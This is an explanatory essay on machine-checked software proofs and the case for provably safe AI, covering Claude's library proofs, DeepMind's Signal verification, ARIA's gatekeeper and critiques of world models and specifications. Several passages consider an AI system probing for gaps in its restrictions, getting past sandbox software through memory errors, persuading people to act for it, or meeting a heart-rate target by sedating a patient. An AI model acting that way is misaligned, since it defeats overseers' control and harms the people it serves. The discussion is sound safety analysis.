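Suppose someone planted a bug that made one of these libraries crash on a single permitted input. Random tests would probably miss it, but the no-crash theorem would be false, and a sound checker couldn't accept a proof of it. If a proof still passed, the checker, the specification or the model of the processor would have to be wrong.

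The 239 proofs don't give a success rate, because Claude also failed to prove some targets. EconoTimes reports that Anthropic is publishing the specifications for some of those unproved targets. Where Claude had to repair a library first, the theorem covers the repaired version, so users benefit only after they install the repair.

### What the crash proofs leave out

The guarantee applies to a type of computer that few people have. Anthropic acknowledges, in a passage quoted in *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026), that most people run these libraries on x86 or ARM processors. The model also assumes a single-threaded program with all its library code built in, a fixed amount of memory and a simplified version of Linux.

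Leip's project addresses part of that gap. It began in mid-September 2026, and six weeks later the team published what it believes is the first machine-checked proof about a complete run of an x86 Linux program built with glibc, the usual C library on Linux. Before such a program reaches its own first line, it typically executes about ten times as many distinct instructions as its RISC-V counterpart. The routine that compares two pieces of text has 14 instructions in the RISC-V version and 316 in the version glibc selects for the team's processor. The theorem assumes that exact processor and does not rule out a crash during start-up.

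The "no crash" property also leaves out a large class of faults. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) defines a logic bug as behaviour that conflicts with the implicit rules for how the software should work, and notes that such bugs rarely trigger the failures that automated tools detect. For example, a payment program may charge a customer twice without crashing.

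Parts of the October project proved more than the absence of crashes. According to OpenNET, Claude proved that the Linux kernel's code for the zlib compression format follows the published standard. It also wrote an interpreter for a subset of Python and proved that it matches a formal description of CPython, the standard Python interpreter. The researchers then ran more than 1.7 million random programs on both interpreters. The results agreed in 99.95% of cases, and the differences were all known edge cases. The proof covers every program in the subset, but the evidence that the formal description matches CPython comes from tests.

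### Signal's encryption and Python's internals

In November 2026, Google DeepMind announced AlphaProof Code, a system of AI agents that write proofs about software. Its first major target was the encrypted messaging app Signal. *Formal Verification of Signal's Protocol with Gemini* (Kohli and Chaudhuri, 2026) reports that the agents wrote over three million lines of Lean to verify Signal's core cryptographic protections down to machine instructions. *Google DeepMind Uses AlphaProof Code to Verify a Compiled Signal Harness* (EconoTimes, 2026) gives a total of about 6.5 million lines.

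These are security properties, which are much stronger than a guarantee that a program doesn't crash. An encryption program could have no memory errors and still send every message unencrypted. The proof also applies to the compiled program, which matters because a coding mistake can undermine a well-designed protocol. But it covers only a small test program that sets up one-to-one conversations and exchanges messages, and it leaves out much of Signal's library. Proofs about encryption normally also assume that certain mathematical problems are too hard for an attacker to solve.

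To check the method, DeepMind put two previously fixed bugs back into a separate copy of the code, and in both cases the system produced a machine-checked proof that the copy was insecure (Schock, 2026, *AlphaProof Code*). Such a proof is stronger evidence of a flaw than a failed attempt to prove the code secure, which could just mean that the prover wasn't good enough. The whole process took four weeks, and people had to review only about 1% of the code. If that means 1% of the Lean code, they still had to review about 60,000 lines.

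Tegmark, one of the main advocates of provably safe AI, is now also working to verify ordinary software that people wrote. He is involved in Signal Shot, a separate public effort to verify Signal. The plan from his Beneficial AI Foundation begins with abstract models of the protocols and of an attacker.

*Formalizing CPython*, by Andrews and Zhang (2026), comes closer to the running example, because the proof about the edited adder assumes that Python itself works as expected. They had Claude Opus 5.5 copy CPython's functions into Lean line by line. One of the copied functions calculates how many numbers a range contains, which for `range(10)` is

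1 + (10 − 1 − 0) / 1 = 10

and that is the number of passes in the published adder's loop. The agents tested each copy against real Python on tens of thousands of inputs before proving anything about it, and a second agent reviewed the result. By November, 4,071 functions had passed, about 16% of the code that needs checking. The work led to 418 bug reports, of which about 55 describe ways for ordinary Python code to crash the interpreter or corrupt memory. Since Python has no precise written definition, the Lean copies record what CPython does, and someone still has to judge whether a strange result is a bug.

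### How much faster, and how reliable

According to slides from Lean (2026), Ilya Sergey of the National University of Singapore used Claude to help verify the borrow checker of Move, a language for financial contracts on blockchains. A borrow checker rejects programs that misuse references to shared data. The proof has 39,000 lines and took 27 working days, compared with an estimated five to six months without AI, so the work went about four or five times faster. Claude handled the routine cases and repaired broken proofs, but Sergey had to supply the new ideas. The reasoning about function calls took two days.

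Benchmark scores for proving have risen quickly. VERINA, the benchmark for writing code with specifications and proofs, contains 189 tasks. When it appeared in 2025, the best general-purpose model proved fewer than 5% of them in one attempt. Logical Intelligence's *Aleph Prover* now reports scores of 100% for Aleph and 96.8% for Harmonic's Aristotle. On a set of 100 tasks from real software, it reports 94% for Aleph, 69% for Aristotle and 65% for Gemini 3 Pro. Aleph and Aristotle are specialised provers, so their gains over the 2025 result also reflect a change from general-purpose models.

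A perfect score on 189 tasks still allows a failure rate of up to about 1.6% on similar tasks, by the 3/n bound. That matters less here than for most AI systems, because the user can see when the prover has failed to produce a proof the checker accepts, and can try again. The dangerous failure is a valid proof of the wrong theorem, which a high score for finding proofs does not prevent.

### The case for provably safe AI

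Tegmark and Omohundro argued in 2023 that mathematical proof is the only path to AI systems that are far more capable than people and still controllable. They consider testing inadequate because a very capable system may meet situations that no tester imagined, or may look for gaps in its restrictions. The attacker in the KataGo experiments similarly looked for positions from which KataGo would lose. No system, however intelligent, can do what a sound proof rules out, provided that the proof's assumptions hold.

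People could not write proofs about very complex systems by hand, but a powerful AI could. Nobody would have to trust the AI, because checking a proof is much easier than finding one. Kleppmann (2025) makes the same point about everyday programming in *Prediction*. It doesn't matter if a language model "hallucinates" a bad proof, because the checker rejects it and the model has to try again.

Tegmark and Omohundro would build this check into hardware. A program would come with a proof that it obeys certain rules, and the machine would run it only if the proof passed. The rules could be simple and require no definition of human values. For example, they could allow a system to run only in one place, or only until a certain date.

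The events of 2026 support the claim about finding and checking proofs. Claude and AlphaProof Code produced proofs that no person could read in full, and small checkers accepted them. The bug in Lean's kernel showed that Kleppmann was too optimistic in thinking it would be virtually impossible to get an invalid proof past a checker. But repairing a faulty checker is much easier than establishing whether a powerful AI is honest.

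### World model, specification and verifier

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple et al., 2024), whose co-authors include Tegmark and Omohundro, gives a broader framework with three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the AI system's actions affect its surroundings. A safety specification states which effects are acceptable. A verifier produces a checkable proof that the system meets the specification according to the world model. The proof may set an upper limit on the probability of harm instead of ruling harm out.

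Suppose an AI system decides when to charge and discharge a large battery. The world model would describe how the battery heats up, with a range of values for anything uncertain, such as the weather. The specification could require the temperature to stay below 50°C. For each proposed schedule, the verifier would look for a proof that the temperature stays below that limit in every case the model allows. If it found none, the battery would follow a simple, cautious schedule.

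The proof here is about the schedule, so nobody has to understand the network or extract a program from it. That avoids the main difficulty with distilling algorithms, but someone has to write a world model, which the adder didn't need.

The guarantee is only as good as that model. If the proof shows that the chance of breaking the specification is at most ε when the model is right, and the chance that the model is wrong in some important way is δ, then

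overall chance of breaking the specification ≤ ε + δ

If ε is one in a million and δ is one in a hundred, the limit is about one in a hundred, and only better evidence about the battery would lower it much.

The largest attempt to put the framework into practice is Safeguarded AI, a programme of the British government's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). ARIA launched it in 2024, under Dalrymple's direction and with a budget of £59 million, to build a "gatekeeper", an AI system that uses world models and proofs to check what other AI systems do. The gatekeeper was intended for bounded tasks such as balancing an electricity grid. Grids are a sensible choice because engineers already have good models of them and know what must not happen. For the same reason, success with grids would not settle whether the approach works for a general-purpose assistant, which can receive any request.

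### Extraction is far behind capability

Tegmark's original route, in which people extract a network's knowledge as a program and prove that program correct, is limited instead by the extraction step. Methods that produce complete programs have worked on small networks trained for one task. For language models, researchers can write programs that roughly imitate some attention heads. Claude wrote millions of lines of valid proof in 2026, but nobody can extract the procedure it used to find them.

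Tegmark later conjectured that more of a network's knowledge becomes extractable as networks improve. Small-scale experiments by Huang's group give this some support. Extraction worked mainly for networks that generalised to longer inputs, possibly because better networks contain cleaner algorithms. But the tasks, such as sorting, were known to have short programs, so the experiments can't show what happens when no short program exists.

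Much of what a large model has learned may not fit in any short program. A counting argument shows this is possible in principle. There are 2<sup>n</sup> lists of n bits, but fewer than 2<sup>n−20</sup> programs that are more than 20 bits shorter than n bits. So programs that short can produce fewer than one in a million of those lists. Human knowledge isn't random, but it includes a huge number of separate details, such as which plants are poisonous, how people in different places use the same word, and which drugs interact. Any program with that knowledge has to contain those details in some form.

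Size alone needn't prevent a proof. One can prove that a database with a billion records always returns the record that somebody stored, because the proof concerns only the short program that looks records up. A good deal of factual knowledge could be put in a table and looked up the same way, though the proof wouldn't show that the records are true.

Proof is much less promising for judgement. When a model decides whether an email is a threat, its answer may depend on thousands of weak cues that interact. We could write the network out exactly as a program of billions of multiplications, but that program would be as hard to understand as the network, and there would still be no independent definition of "threat" to prove it against. The critics seem to be right here, and making proofs easier to produce doesn't help.

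Some tasks don't need extraction because an AI system can write the program directly, which is Tegmark and Omohundro's other route. Claude wrote its Python interpreter this way, using whatever it had learned about interpreters to produce ordinary code, and the proof is about that code. Proofs are now easier to produce, which makes this route far more practical than it was in 2023. It is now often the more obvious choice for a task with a clear specification, and extraction is mainly of interest when a network has learned a procedure that no language model can write down.

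### The physical world is hard to model

In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024), Andrew Dickson argues that we should not expect strong guarantees about what AI systems do in the physical world. Proofs work on complete sets of rules, which nobody has for biology or most of chemistry. He gives the example of a machine that makes DNA. Proving that it will never produce something harmful to people would require predicting what any given sequence does inside a human body.

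Dickson adds that a model needs accurate data about the starting conditions. In some systems, small errors grow quickly, and a faster prover doesn't reduce the accuracy needed. If an error doubles every day, extending a ten-day forecast to twenty days without making it less reliable requires measurements about a thousand times as accurate, and extending it to thirty days requires measurements about a million times as accurate.

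The best reply is that engineers rarely need to predict everything, because they can restrict the system until a crude model is enough. For example, if a DNA synthesizer is meant to make only sequences from an approved list, engineers can prove that its software never departs from the list, and they don't need a model of the human body to do so. Similarly, they can calculate a car's braking by assuming the worst road surface the car might meet. Such models are inaccurate in detail, but they err on the safe side.

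The reply is convincing for machines with a narrow job, but the restrictions also rule out useful actions. A laboratory designing a new medicine needs sequences that are not on any list, and then somebody has to judge whether a new sequence is safe. The people who most want a powerful AI system usually want it for problems of this kind. A rival who accepts no such restrictions may also get more out of the same system.

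Dickson also doubted that advances in AI would improve these models much before it was too late. That pessimism now looks wrong for software, where a proof that once took years can take weeks, but it may still be right for the physical world. An AI system can try thousands of proofs because a proof checker can check each attempt within seconds, but testing whether a model of a cell is accurate requires experiments on cells.

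### Human values are hard to specify

Even with a perfect model of the world, somebody would have to specify what the AI system must not do. A rule such as "Do not harm people" would need a precise definition of harm. Surgeons cut people open, vaccines make some people ill for a day, and an honest reference can keep someone from getting a job. People disagree about whether many such cases count as harm, and whoever wrote the formal definition would have to decide them all in advance.

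A partial specification is more dangerous for a powerful AI system than for an adder. Suppose a system that looks after a hospital patient must keep the heart rate between 50 and 100 beats a minute. Heavy sedation might achieve that. An ordinary program would be unlikely to hit on this method, but a capable system that searches for the easiest way to meet its target might well find it. The proof that the system meets its specification would still be valid. The specification therefore has to be more complete when the system is better at searching.

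Keles describes a similar difficulty in ordinary software by comparing a program to a car. The engine, like a database, has a precise job that can be defined mathematically, while the seat, like a user interface, has to suit people, and there is no formula for that. Most of what people want from an AI assistant is closer to the seat, and for this kind of component one can prove particular facts but not overall correctness.

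AI can help people write specifications by suggesting missing conditions and finding cases where a draft gives a strange result. Tolmach and Klaus report that Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code at Anthropic, asked Claude Opus 5.5 to formalise some of the company's code and got 16 sets of fixes from a couple of short prompts. They regard this as an excellent way to find bugs, but it does not show whether the code is correct. They argue that as proofs become easier to produce, specification and modelling become the bottleneck.

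The sheer number of specifications could make reviewing them harder. Keles guesses that AI has multiplied the amount of "formally verified" software by perhaps a thousand. When a verified compiler was rare, other researchers studied its theorem for years and built further systems on it, and even then it had bugs. Nobody can give that attention to thousands of new theorems a month. Leip points out that some of the reviewing needs to be done only once, since many proofs can share the same checker and the same model of the processor. The statement about each program still needs its own review.

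### Proofs about the software around an AI system

As proofs become easier to produce, they can contribute to AI safety even if nobody proves a theorem about the AI system itself. A powerful model runs inside ordinary software, which controls the files it can read, the networks it can reach and the commands it can run. A memory error in that software could let the model bypass these controls. Proofs like those for the 123 libraries can rule out such errors in the parts they cover. It is also much easier to specify "this process can never write outside this folder" than "this system is harmless".

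This use fits what provers can do in 2026. The code already exists, its environment is other software, and engineers know fairly well what it should prevent. The use also resembles Tegmark and Omohundro's proposal for simple rules that hardware enforces. An operating system is still a lot of code to verify, though, and the proofs would have to cover several programs running at once, which the October project left out.

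Containment of this kind restricts what a system can do directly. It doesn't ensure that the system's advice is true or that its code does what the system claims, and a model that can talk to people may persuade one of them to do what the software prevents it from doing itself. A company that wants to benefit from a model also has to let some of its output through. If that output is a sorting program, a proof can show that it sorts every list correctly, but if it is a recommended treatment or policy, people have to rely on tests, experience and their own judgement.
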